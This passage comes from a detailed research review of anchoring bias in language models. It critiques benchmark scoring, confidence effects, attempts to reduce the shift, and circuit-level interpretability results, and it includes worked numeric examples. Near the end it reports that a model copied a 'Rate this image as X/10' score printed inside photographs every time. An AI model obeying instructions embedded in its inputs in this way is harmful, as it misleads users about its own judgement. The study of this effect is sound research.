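Across both kinds of question, models counted as anchored on between 22% of questions (Qwen3-235B) and about 61% (Qwen2.5-0.5B). Anchoring falls much more steeply from the weakest to the strongest models when the number is unrelated than when it is a comparative anchor. With unrelated numbers, relative error drops from 0.540 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.114 in GPT-4o and 0.080 in Qwen3-235B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the comparative questions, even the best models counted as anchored about a third of the time. Capable models may treat a slot-machine number as irrelevant but a comparison value as a possible hint, though the different scoring rules make it hard to be sure.

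The percentages in the first row, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, fit the published overall figure of 60.5% only if the model gave enough usable answers to just two of the 60 comparative questions, one of which counted as anchored (1 of 2 and 22 of 36 make 23 of 38). The same arithmetic implies that the comparative scores for Phi-3.5-mini and Falcon3-7B are based on 29 and 26 questions. Every model gave enough usable answers to nearly all of the unrelated-number questions, so the scores in that column can be compared more reliably across models.

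The figures in the table come from models from 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced. Jhang, for example, ran anchoring tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both several generations newer than anything in the table. The comparison between small and large models doesn't show how far current models shift.

### How much of the relative error comes from the number?

Relative error ignores direction, and it doesn't need an anchor to be well above zero. Suppose a model has no firm view of a pelican's weight and says 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, whether or not the prompt mentions a slot machine. Four combinations are then equally likely:

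| Without number | With number | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

The average is 0.21, which is above the team's threshold even though the slot machine had no effect. Discarding the highest and lowest 15% of the answers changes nothing here, since equal numbers of 8s and 12s remain.

The t-test guards against this when the team counts anchored questions. In the pelican example, the average answer is 10 in both conditions, so the test should usually find no significant difference. But the average relative errors in the table cover every scored question, whether or not the difference was significant, so they combine any shift the number caused with the ordinary variation between answers. Part of the fall from 0.540 to 0.080 may therefore be due only to the better models giving steadier answers. Each model also ran at its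 own default sampling settings, which affect how much its answers vary.

The count can also mislead because a question can meet the two conditions for different reasons. Suppose, ignoring the trimming, that a model always answers 8 or 12, and the slot machine raises the share of 12s from 50 in 100 to 70 in 100. The average answer rises by 8%, from 10 to 10.8. With 100 pairs, this rise is statistically significant (p is about 0.01 or lower). The relative error is 0.225, mostly because of noise, so the question counts as anchored even though the real shift is well below 20%.

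Trimming probably produces more false positives. It removes the most extreme answers, so the rest vary less than the model's answers really do, and an ordinary t-test finds significance too easily. Huang and colleagues describe trimming as preprocessing, which suggests that they did it before the test. If so, and if the answers are normally distributed, about 21% of questions with no effect would pass p < 0.05, rather than the intended 5%. The relative-error threshold would screen out many of these, but it is least effective for models whose answers vary a lot. Qwen3-235B's 5% is only two questions out of 40, and either could be a false positive.

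Huang and colleagues compared answers only with and without the whole slot-machine sentence. That sentence adds a number to the prompt, but it also adds extra text, a mention of gambling and an odd change of subject, any of which might alter the answer. They describe no control with a numberless sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped", and no second unanchored run to show how far the answers differ by chance. If adding any sentence at all changed a model's estimates, the t-test would correctly show a significant difference, but the benchmark would wrongly count it as an effect of the number.

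The test also doesn't check whether answers moved towards the number. Owusu and Feldman used the same slot-machine sentence and did check this. Answers from their base models, which had no post-training, moved towards the anchor in at least 92% of cases. Answers from instruction-tuned models did so in 78–86% of cases after a high anchor, but in only 50–64% after a low one. At 50%, movement towards the anchor is no more common than movement away from it, but relative error would count movement in either direction.

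Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the number's effect. Their control prompt kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. They measured how far the expected value over nine multiple-choice answers shifted, as a signed fraction of the answers' range. Two of the models they tested are also in the SynAnchors table. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's expected value fell by 0.141 after a low anchor and rose by 0.202 after a high one, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 0.063 and rose by 0.023.

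So a slot-machine number can shift answers in its direction, at least on average and in models of this size, and the rest of the sentence doesn't explain the shift. This supports the general claim behind SynAnchors, but it doesn't make the individual scores reliable. The multiple-choice options included the anchor itself, which isn't an option in the pelican question. Llama also has the higher relative error in SynAnchors (0.270 against Qwen's 0.233), but Qwen shifts far more in the controlled test.

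Results like these may depend on many such choices. To show this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) sets out 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, which vary the model, the question, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt presents it and the treatment of outliers. SynAnchors uses one rule for outliers and one system prompt, which forbids refusals, so a model that would normally say it doesn't know has to guess. Guesses are presumably easier to shift than answers the model knows.

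### Attempts to reduce the shift

Huang and colleagues tried six ways of reducing anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The simplest was to add the instruction "Interpret the question carefully and think cautiously." Another was to supply a relevant fact that did not reveal the answer. For example, when they asked how much plastic packaging UK homes throw away, they told the model that the country has about 27.8 million households. In a third, they showed the model its previous answer and asked it to rethink and give a more accurate one.

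Two methods changed the model or its output process instead of the prompt's wording. The first, which the team call adversarial fine-tuning, trained each model further on its own conversations without anchors. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The second, DoLa, chooses each token by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. The team tried both lower and higher layers for this contrast.

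The researchers devised the last method, Anti-DP, themselves. They had traced anchoring mainly to the early layers of a network, and they expected explicit reasoning to weaken it. Anti-DP, named in opposition to the dual-process theory of quick and reflective judgement, asks the model to work out in up to 128 tokens how it would assess the question without a reference value. The model then answers again.

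| Method | Llama: index | Llama: relative error | Qwen: index | Qwen: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.270 | 0.463 | 0.233 |
| Careful-thinking instruction | 0.368 | 0.286 | 0.470 | 0.312 |
| Background fact | 0.410 | 0.447 | 0.418 | 0.318 |
| Second attempt | 0.368 | 0.298 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.394 | 0.257 | 0.464 | 0.252 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 0.369 | 0.308 | 0.420 | 0.283 |
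| DoLa, higher layers | 0.377 | 0.308 | 0.393 | 0.283 |
| Anti-DP | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.344 | 0.315 |

Anti-DP did best on the comparative questions. The share counted as anchored fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. The extra turn can't fully explain the drop, since a plain request for a second attempt barely helped Llama and made Qwen worse.

The methods worked much less well on unrelated numbers. Every method raised Qwen's relative error, and only fine-tuning and Anti-DP lowered Llama's. Even with Anti-DP, the share of these questions that counted as anchored rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen. One possible reason is that Anti-DP's instruction refers to an initial reference value. A comparative question supplies that value but a slot-machine sentence does not, so the instruction might draw attention to a number that the model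 would otherwise have ignored.

Another possibility is that some methods made the answers more variable, which would raise the relative error even if the number had no more influence. The background fact is especially hard to interpret because it is supposed to change the answer. If the team added it to the prompts with the unrelated number but not to the prompts without one, the jump from 0.270 to 0.447 in Llama could be largely due to useful information.

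Fine-tuning was the only method that reduced the share of unrelated-number questions that showed anchoring in both models, from 29.0% to 25.0% in Llama and from 35.0% to 27.5% in Qwen. These figures may understate its effect, because the team retested only the questions not used in training and kept the original results for the rest, which therefore could not improve. Still, the changes amount to a handful of questions, and Qwen's average relative error rose slightly.

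Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the methods removes anchoring and that reasoning reduces it most. The comparative results for Anti-DP are decent evidence for the second point, but the two reasoning models add less evidence than the table might suggest. DeepSeek-R1 counted as anchored on 19 comparative questions and Qwen3-235B on 20, against 22 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. With unrelated numbers, DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same relative error as GPT-4o (0.112 against 0.114) and counted as anchored on slightly more questions.

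The team also had DeepSeek-R1 judge whether each passage of its own written reasoning relied on the anchor. Passages that did were more common on questions that counted as anchored. This fits the idea that other considerations can displace an anchor, but the same pattern would appear if the model relied on the anchor whenever it had no better information. In that case, more reasoning might not help. A direct test would give one model the same slot-machine questions with reasoning on and off, but Huang and colleagues report results for Qwen3-235B only in thinking mode.

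## How confidence and knowledge limit the effect

Huang and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers they were unlikely to know. An irrelevant number presumably changes a model's answer less when the model knows the answer. But knowing an answer normally means being both right and confident, and either could reduce the number's effect. Owusu and Feldman measured correctness and confidence separately in language models. They found that the more confident a model was, the less a slot-machine number changed its answers, whether or not those answers were right.

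### Being sure and being right

The main analysis used 50 questions from OpAQ, a public collection of data from anchoring experiments on people, and a replication used 99. The six models were the base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The base versions were trained only to predict text, the instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow requests, and the distilled versions were trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger reasoning model, R1.

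Every question had nine candidate answers, like the ages for Gandhi. Certainty is the highest probability a model gives any of the nine when the prompt has no slot-machine number. Accuracy compares the model's answers to those same prompts with the truth. A model can be certain but inaccurate, for example if it gives a wrong age a probability of 0.9.

To measure how much the number changed a model's answers, the researchers used total variation distance (TVD). It adds up the changes in all the probabilities, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall, and halves the total:

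TVD = ½ × (|change for candidate 1| + … + |change for candidate 9|)

Without the halving, probability that moved from one candidate to another would count twice. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to candidates that had none before. The table shows an invented case with three candidates and two ways a model might respond to the number 80.

| Candidate | No number | Response A | Response B |
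|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected answer | 75.5 | 77.0 | 75.5 |
| TVD | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A fifth of the probability moved in both responses, so the TVD is 0.2 for each and doesn't distinguish between them. In A, it moved to the answer 80, which raised the expected answer by 1.5. In B, it moved from 75 to the two neighbouring answers, which left the expected answer unchanged.

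Across all six models, the distance fell as certainty rose, with a coefficient of −0.037. The coefficient's size depends on how the regression scales certainty, so its sign is more informative. Accuracy had no reliable relationship with the distance (p = .48). Owusu and Feldman conclude that confidently wrong models resist anchors as well as accurate ones do. That is slightly stronger than a non-significant result supports, because they could have missed a modest effect of accuracy. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that models resist anchors because they know the facts.

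The link between certainty and resistance was steeper in the models with post-training. High anchors also moved the models more than low ones did.

### How much of this is arithmetic?

An anchor may shift a confident model's answers less even if it acts on that model just as strongly. Suppose again that a number in the prompt doubles the weight of the candidate that repeats it, this time regardless of how confident the model is. The table compares two models choosing among nine candidates. One is the earlier model, which has no preference among them. The other gives a probability of 0.92 to a single answer, different from the anchor, and 0.01 to each of the others.

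| | Unsure model | Sure model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor's probability before | 0.111 | 0.010 |
| Anchor's probability after | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| TVD | 0.089 | 0.010 |

The same push moves nine times as much probability in the unsure model. This is true whether or not the sure model's top answer is correct, so this arithmetic alone could produce both main results. It could also produce the steeper link if post-training made the push stronger. For example, if the anchor's weight quadrupled, the two distances would be 0.22 and 0.03.

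Confident models may not have any special way of discounting irrelevant numbers. The number may raise the anchor's odds by the same factor in a confident model as in a less confident one, but be less likely to change the confident model's answer because those odds started lower. Researchers could check this by comparing the odds each model gives the anchor with and without the number in the prompt. In the example, the odds double in both models. The explanation hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether an answer will move.

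The greater effect of high anchors may have a similar cause. In the Gandhi prompts, the high anchor, 79, is one year from the correct age, while the low anchor, 64, is 14 years from it. Even without an anchor, a model with a rough idea of the answer gives 79 a higher probability than 64, so doubling the probability of 79 has more effect. How far this explains the overall asymmetry depends on whether the high anchors in the other questions are also closer to the correct answers.

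Certainty also depends on the list of candidate answers. If a model splits all its probability equally among Gandhi having died at 76, 77, 78 or 79, its certainty is only 0.25, yet its answer could shift by at most three years within that range.

### Changed answers that don't follow the number

Because TVD ignores direction, Owusu and Feldman also calculated how often the expected answer moved towards the number.

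| Version | Llama, low | Llama, high | Qwen, low | Qwen, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 92% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| Instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% | 50% | 86% |
| Distilled | 92% | 84% | 74% | 90% |

Overall, 82.5% of the shifts were towards the number. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.63 between TVD and the size of the change in the expected answer, which they take as support for using TVD to measure anchoring. But the correlation uses the absolute size of the change, so answers that moved away from the number would strengthen it too.

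So the low number changed the instruction-tuned Qwen's answers without reliably anchoring them. Owusu and Feldman acknowledge that in such cases TVD may reflect "general instability" in the estimates.

This weakens the finding about post-training, because the instruction-tuned models are among those with the steeper link. These models might simply be easily disturbed, when unsure, by any odd sentence before a question. The high anchors are better evidence of anchoring, since most of those shifts went in the expected direction. The researchers could settle this by relating certainty to the signed shift, separately for high and low numbers. They could also use the control from their later circuit study, which keeps the slot-machine sentence but hides its number.

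### Familiar facts and invented quantities

Knowledge and certainty usually go together. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose tested extremes of both by asking OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about general-knowledge quantities and about quantities for invented commodities. Bose asked each kind of question under six conditions, which combined three personas (none, agreeable or sceptical) with a system prompt that did or didn't announce a study of anchoring bias.

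The median anchoring index stayed at 0 for familiar facts and close to 1 for invented quantities in every condition. Announcing the study didn't reduce anchoring. With no persona, the index for invented quantities rose from 0.95 to 1.01.

The median would still be 0 if two items in five had shifted. It also doesn't reflect the 3 to 4% of replies to the invented questions in which the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

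An index near 1 may mean that the model had nothing better to go on than the number in the prompt, rather than that it is severely biased. Suppose that a prompt mentions the number 40 and asks for the price of a crate of a fruit that doesn't exist. There is no true price, and 40 is the only clue to what the questioner has in mind. If the model has to give a figure, no other would be a better choice. Bose gives this explanation and bias equal weight. The explanation is less convincing when the prompt announces a study of anchoring, because anyone familiar with such studies would suspect that the number was arbitrary. Even then, the model has no better figure to give, and the best answer would be that it doesn't know.

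People usually fall between these extremes. Bose's human benchmark is an index of about 0.49, from questions that people know something about but can't answer with certainty. Bose concludes that gpt-oss-120B lacks this middle range, in which people rely partly on the anchor and partly on what they know. That conclusion is premature because the experiment included no questions of intermediate familiarity and tested only one model at one sampling setting.

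Huang and colleagues' questions, which were obscure but mostly real, fall closer to the middle, and so do their models' average indices on the comparative questions. But a middling average can come from a mixture of extremes. DeepSeek-R1 would average roughly the 0.278 it scored if it adopted nearly the whole anchor on the third of questions that counted as anchored and ignored it on the rest. Human averages are ambiguous in the same way, as Schweickart noted about people who receive advice.

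Certainty may also protect people from anchoring less than it protects models. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reports strong anchoring even when people judged ages, where they were rather certain of their answers. Knowing how credible the anchor's source was made no difference.

### Is it rational to rely on a number when unsure?

Psychologists have defended human anchoring as a sensible response to uncertainty. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, presents it as a good use of limited time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

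1. What a person knows about a quantity makes some values more plausible than others.
2. People can't survey all these values at once, so they start from a number already in mind and adjust it in small steps that tend towards more plausible values.
3. After enough steps the starting number no longer matters, but each step removes less error than the one before.
4. Each step takes time, and time has a cost.
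5. A rational person stops when another step would cost more than it saves.

So a rational person will often stop while the estimate is still too close to the starting number. Suppose someone starts 40 units from their best estimate, each step halves the gap, and each step counts as 4 units of error. The total penalty after zero, one, two, three and four steps is 40, 24, 18, 17 and 18.5. The total is lowest after three steps, so they should stop there, still 5 units short. If each step counts as 8 units, they should stop after two, 10 units short. Lieder reports two experiments that confirmed the general prediction. People's bias grew when time was penalized more heavily and shrank when errors were.

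Uncertainty slows the adjustment away from the anchor. In the formal version of the account, a proposed step to a less plausible value can still be accepted, with a probability equal to the new value's plausibility divided by the old one's. Suppose a person's best estimate is 50 and they have adjusted down to 70. If their belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a proposed step the wrong way, to 75, has a 1% chance of being accepted. If the standard deviation is 50, the chance is 96%, so the less certain person wanders and stays near the anchor for longer. This holds whether or not 50 is the true answer, which is why Owusu and Feldman's results seem to fit the account.

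The fourth premise fits poorly. When a researcher reads the probabilities of nine candidate answers directly, the model has passed each token through the same layers whether its confidence was high or low. It can't save time by stopping early, so it has no trade-off to make.

Models that reason in writing before they answer provide a fairer test of whether more reasoning weakens the anchor. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models from four families five managerial decisions that contained an anchor. All seven moved towards it, by an average of 16% of the answer scale. The amount of reasoning varied between conditions (Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used no reasoning tokens in one and averaged between 437 and 620 in the others), but longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shift. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring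 on all five items, but only by 1.5% of the scale (p = .057). Kraishan could have missed a benefit from longer reasoning, because the study had only five items and average reasoning length never exceeded about 3,400 tokens. But the results don't support the idea that models anchor because they stop reasoning too soon.

A simpler defence doesn't depend on the cost of thinking. Someone who is unsure should learn from whatever evidence is available, and the less they know, the more they should learn. This works for the invented fruit, but it fails for a number openly drawn at random. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an age once the number is known:

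P(age | number) = P(age) × P(number | age) / P(number)

A slot machine is just as likely to stop on 79 if Gandhi died at 70 as if he died at 78. P(number | age) therefore equals P(number) for every age, so the two terms cancel in Bayes' rule and the reader's belief about his age stays unchanged. This holds however unsure the reader is, although an unsure reader should give more weight to real evidence.

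This objection is slightly weaker against Lieder's account, because even a random number can serve as a starting point. Starting there is rational only if finding a better starting point would take more effort than it saves. That may be true of a person who already has the number in mind and would need effort to come up with another, but it is less plausible for a language model, which can produce an unanchored estimate in a single pass when the prompt omits the slot-machine sentence.

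A model may still do better on average by letting nearby numbers influence its answers when it is unsure, because numbers near a question are usually relevant to it. This could explain the shift after a slot-machine number, but it doesn't make that shift correct. A model would do even better if it considered where the number came from. Jhang tested whether models do this by presenting the same numbers as random output and as a reliable reference.

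### Certainty as a warning sign

If irrelevant numbers shift a model's answers more when it is unsure, users could treat low certainty as a sign that an answer is vulnerable. A developer with access to the model's probabilities could check the highest one, and anyone else could ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary.

A user who can ask the question without the irrelevant number has little need for a warning based on the model's certainty, because they can just use that answer. The warning would help more with a long document full of figures, when the user can't tell which of them matter. But then the user has to measure certainty with the number still in the prompt, and the number may make the model look sure. On the invented quantities, gpt-oss-120B mostly gave answers close to the anchor, so someone who repeated such a question would see close agreement and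 might mistake it for knowledge.

Owusu and Feldman's coefficient also describes an average tendency, so it doesn't give a threshold below which an answer is unsafe, or the number of harmless answers such a threshold would flag.

The check misses confident wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 74 a probability of 0.9 as Gandhi's age at death. It will probably still answer 74 after a slot machine stops on 64 or 79, so the check won't flag the answer, although it is four years too low. The check will flag a model that narrowly prefers the correct answer, 78. A user who took stability as a sign of accuracy would therefore trust the model with the wrong answer.

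The same confidence might also make a model ignore useful numbers. If the user pasted in a biography that gave the correct age, a model that was sure the answer was 74 might not change it. Owusu and Feldman tested only irrelevant numbers, so their results don't show whether this happens. But the larger models in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge* kept to what they had learned when examples in the prompt contradicted it.

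## Where the anchor acts inside the network

A model's certainty helps predict how far a slot-machine number will move its answer, but it doesn't reveal which parts of the network carry the number's influence. Researchers can look for those parts by changing the network's internal values while it processes a prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

### Swapping one hidden state at a time

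The basic technique is activation patching. A researcher starts with two prompts that ask the same question, one after "The slot machine stopped on 49" and the other after "The slot machine stopped on XX". Suppose the model's expected answer is 36 with the 49 and 30 with the XX. The researcher runs both prompts and saves every hidden state, then runs the 49 prompt again, replacing the hidden state at one token in one layer with the one saved from the XX prompt. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

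If the expected answer falls from 36 to 32, the replaced hidden state carried about two-thirds of the anchor's effect. If the answer stays at 36, either the effect didn't depend on that hidden state or other hidden states supplied the same information. Repeating the swap for every token and layer shows where the anchor matters. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that every hidden state has a counterpart.

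Patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer, which Takagi and colleagues' probes did not. But the swap replaces everything that differs between the two prompts, including the number's size, its digits and the fact that it is a number. A successful patch therefore shows where in the network the anchor influences the answer, but not which of these differences is responsible.

### Causal tracing in one Llama model

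Huang and colleagues used a version of this technique called causal tracing. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten questions on which models had counted as anchored, six with a comparison and four with an unrelated number. Each question required three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processed the whole prompt, including the anchor, and the team saved its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the model's initial lists of numbers for certain key tokens. These included the anchor and the subject of the question and, in the comparative prompts, the words "higher" and "lower" and the model's first reply.
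3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean internal value, at one token and one layer.

They then measured how much the restored value helped the model recover its original prediction for the next token:

recovery = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. If noise produces a divergence of 1.2 and restoring one value reduces it to 0.9, the recovery is 0.3.

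The team did this separately for each layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. In the comparative prompts, restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" helped, but generally no more than restoring the subject of the final question. The model's first reply barely mattered. Unrelated numbers had some effect, though less than the question's subject. In both kinds of prompt, the anchor's tokens mattered mainly before the middle layers, and Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that happens early in the network.

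The results support the narrower claim that the hidden states at the anchor's own position stop mattering after the early layers. By then, information about the anchor may already have passed to later tokens, as with the question mark in Takagi and colleagues' prompts. The early peak would look the same even if the number altered the estimate only at the end of the prompt.

The recovery score also doesn't measure which way the anchor moves the estimate. Restoring 2,500 in the question about Norwegian fjords might help because it pulls the estimate towards 2,500, or just because it indicates roughly how many digits the answer should have. The subject matters more than the anchor, as expected, since a model can't answer a question about a pelican without identifying the subject. That comparison doesn't show that the anchor's pull is weak.

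### Measuring the contest between two answers

Owusu and colleagues chose a directional measure. They turned 100 questions from OpAQ into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. The model replies with a letter, and the team varied the order of the options so that a preference for a particular letter would not distort the results.

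The measure compares two of the nine letters:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. If m falls by 1, the odds of the correct option against the anchor option fall by a factor of about 2.7. This factor is the same however sure the model was, so m avoids the arithmetic that can make confident models look more resistant. The team subtracted m for the matching control with Xs from m for each anchored prompt.

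The table shows the average change in m and how closely it followed the expected-value shift across questions (as a rank correlation).

| Model | Change in m, low anchor | Change in m, high anchor | Correlation, low | Correlation, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28 | −2.29 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.69 | −7.10 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
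| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78 | −1.41 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The anchor option gained on the correct one in every case, but the amount varied widely. A change of −7.10 cuts the odds of the correct option over the anchor option by a factor of about 1,200, while −0.12 cuts them by only 11%.

The last row is a reason for caution. After a high anchor, m fell more than four times as far in the instruction-tuned Llama as in the base version, but the tuned model's expected value rose only about half as much (0.023 of the answer range, against 0.042). The correlation is only 0.18, so the connections that change m in the tuned model may not be the ones that change its estimate.

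### Finding the connections that matter

The team then searched for a circuit, a subset of the network that accounts for the change in m. They treated each attention head and MLP as a node and each connection between two nodes as an edge. Patching every edge in turn would be very slow, because even GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

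Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every swap at once. It uses the gradient, which is how fast m changes as the value passing along an edge increases slightly. The estimate multiplies this by the difference between the edge's values in the two runs:

estimated effect = (anchored value − control value) × gradient

Suppose an edge carries a value of 1 after the control prompt and 3 after the anchored one, and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect of the swap is (3 − 1) × −0.4, or −0.8. In a real model each edge carries many values, so the method multiplies each difference by its gradient and adds up the products.

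This estimate goes wrong when the gradient at the starting point is unrepresentative. Suppose m stays constant as the value rises from 1 to 2, then falls steeply as it rises from 2 to 3. The gradient at 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero too, although the full swap would change m considerably. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. If the gradients at five blends are 0, 0, −0.5, −1 and −1, their average is −0.5, and the estimated effect is 2 × −0.5, or −1. The method blends the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, because no text is halfway between "49" and "XX".

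Once every edge has a score, researchers can rank the edges by size and keep, for example, the top 5%. A high rank is still only an estimate, so Owusu and colleagues tested each circuit with an actual intervention. They ran the control prompt and left the circuit's edges alone, but gave all the other edges their values from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries the anchor's influence, protecting it should keep m close to its control value, even though the anchor now affects the rest of the network. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

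f = (m with only C protected − m with nothing protected) / (m with everything protected − m with nothing protected)

Suppose m is 3.0 after the control prompt and 1.0 after the anchored one. If protecting the circuit brings m to 2.8, its faithfulness is (2.8 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0), or 0.9. A circuit that makes no difference leaves m at 1.0 and scores 0. One that brings m to 3.4 scores 1.2, because the model then favours the correct option more than it did after the control prompt.

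### How well the circuits work

The team tested circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and scored each method by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. With integrated gradients, the edge method scored between 0.915 and 0.971 across the four models and both anchors. Methods that ranked whole components instead of edges scored between 0.361 and 0.714. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend more on particular connections between components than on a few components that always pass it on.

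Small circuits have little effect on these areas. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges can add at most 0.05, while half of the horizontal scale covers circuits that keep more than 50%. Random sets of edges scored about 0.25 in most cases, even though small random sets recovered almost nothing, because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole network. A straight line from 0 at 50% of the edges to 1 at 100% already covers an area of 0.25.

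The results for circuits that keep about 5% of the edges are more informative. For each model and anchor, the table shows the faithfulness of the model's own circuit for that anchor, its circuit for the opposite anchor, and the circuit for the same anchor from the other version of the model (base or instruction-tuned).

| Model and anchor | Own circuit | Opposite anchor's circuit | Other version's circuit |
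|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Random sets of the same size scored about 0, so a twentieth of the edges can carry most of the anchor's effect on m. But the tuned Llama's own circuit for low anchors recovered only 41%, although its area was 0.915.

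Low and high anchors act through many of the same connections. At this size, 66–71% of the edges in a model's low-anchor circuit were also in its high-anchor circuit, whereas two random sets of edges would share about 5%. In most cases, a circuit for one anchor also worked reasonably well for the other. Some overlap is expected because both prompts contain the same sentence about a slot machine and the same nine options. Any process by which the number affects the choice of letter would presumably use similar connections for 15 and 49.

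Circuits from the base and tuned versions of a model overlapped almost as much (64–66%), but some transferred badly. The tuned Qwen's low-anchor circuit recovered only 0.291 of the effect in base Qwen, compared with 0.917 for base Qwen's own circuit. This illustrates a warning from Hanna and colleagues that high overlap does not guarantee faithfulness, because two circuits can share most of their edges and differ in the few that matter most.

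Owusu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning changes which sparse edges matter. That may be right, but other results suggest that the rankings are also unstable at this size. The tuned Qwen's high-anchor circuit recovered 0.777 of the low anchor's effect in base Qwen, much more than its low-anchor circuit did. The tuned Llama's high-anchor circuit also worked better on low anchors than the circuit selected for them. Both results are hard to explain if each ranking correctly identifies the best edges for its own case. The 0.291 figure is a good reason to recheck a circuit after further training, but it isn't clear evidence that training rerouted the anchor's influence.

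### Different depths in Qwen and Llama

In the Llama models, most of the total score came from edges that start fairly early in the network, with a sharp drop after the middle. In the Qwen models, more of the score came from the middle and late layers. The low- and high-anchor profiles were almost identical within each model (correlations above 0.99), so the choice of anchor doesn't explain the difference between families.

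Huang and colleagues traced the same tuned Llama, and the circuit study supports their finding for that model with evidence that isn't limited to the anchor's own tokens. But the study doesn't support the claim that anchoring is an early-layer effect in all models. Huang and colleagues might have reached a different conclusion if they had traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Connections between attention heads and MLPs are also more common in the circuits than chance would predict. They make up less than 5% of all edges but 18–31% of those in the top 5%. This suggests that the models do more than move the number from place to place through attention, although it doesn't show what the MLPs compute.

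### Copying the number or shifting the estimate

The anchor might raise the probability of its own value alone (copying) or of all values near it (a magnitude shift). A circuit could produce either effect, so finding a circuit doesn't show that the model's representation of the quantity changed.

The model answers the multiple-choice questions with a letter, so copying would mean finding the option that contains the number from the slot-machine sentence and favouring its letter, rather than repeating "49". Since the anchor is always one of the nine options, either copying or a magnitude shift would lower m.

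The table shows an invented case with five options. Without the anchor, 49, the model assigns all five the same logit. Copying adds 1 to the logit of 49. The magnitude shift changes the five logits by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

| | Control | Copying | Magnitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Probability of 21 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Probability of 27 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
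| Probability of 38 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Probability of 49 (anchor) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Change in m | | −1 | −1 |
| Expected answer | 30.0 | 34.9 | 38.0 |
| Expected answer, leaving out 49 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 29.8 |

Copying and a magnitude shift change m by the same amount, and both raise the expected answer. Only the last row, the average of the other four options, clearly separates them. Copying takes probability from those four options in equal proportion, so their average stays the same. A magnitude shift also raises the probability of 38 relative to 15, so the average of the four rises.

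Models can behave in ways that resemble either pattern. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed "Rate this image as X/10" on each of 700 street photographs and had six models that process images rate their visual appeal from 0 to 10. When asked for a score without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the printed number every time that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Gemma-4-E4B's scores changed by only 0.63 points on average. The printed text is an instruction, so these numbers aren't irrelevant, and a small average change could still include some exact copying.

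### The pull of any word already in the prompt

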